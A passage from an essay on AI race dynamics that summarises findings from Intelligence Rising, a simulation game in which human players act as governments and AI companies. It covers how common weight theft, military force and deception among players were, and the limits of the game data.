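Distillation tests only how developers respond to a slow and partial kind of copying. Players can steal more directly in a simulation called Intelligence Rising, where they act as governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, that are all trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, and lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all of them.

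As Habryka would expect, there was often no single winner, because teams frequently reached transformative AI at the same time. But players tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival able to steal has less need to attack, but in these games widespread espionage was evidently not enough to reassure the losers.

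Players did reach international agreements, and good outcomes almost always required coordination. But cooperation was hard and usually came about only when governments imposed it. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, players struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. This fits the critics' warning that theft does not help rivals keep an agreement.

The games cannot show what effect theft had, because it was so common that there is no obvious group of games without it to compare with the rest. The findings also come from the recollections of three people who ran the games, not from a count of what happened in each one. And players can take risks that real governments would avoid.

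After running the games, the three facilitators came to believe that it was critical for an agreement to assure both democratic and non-democratic governments of their autonomy, so that neither side feared the other would use AI to overthrow it. Theft gives a follower some protection against this for as long as it can keep stealing. A promise from the leader could give the same protection without spreading the technology, but only if the follower believed it.
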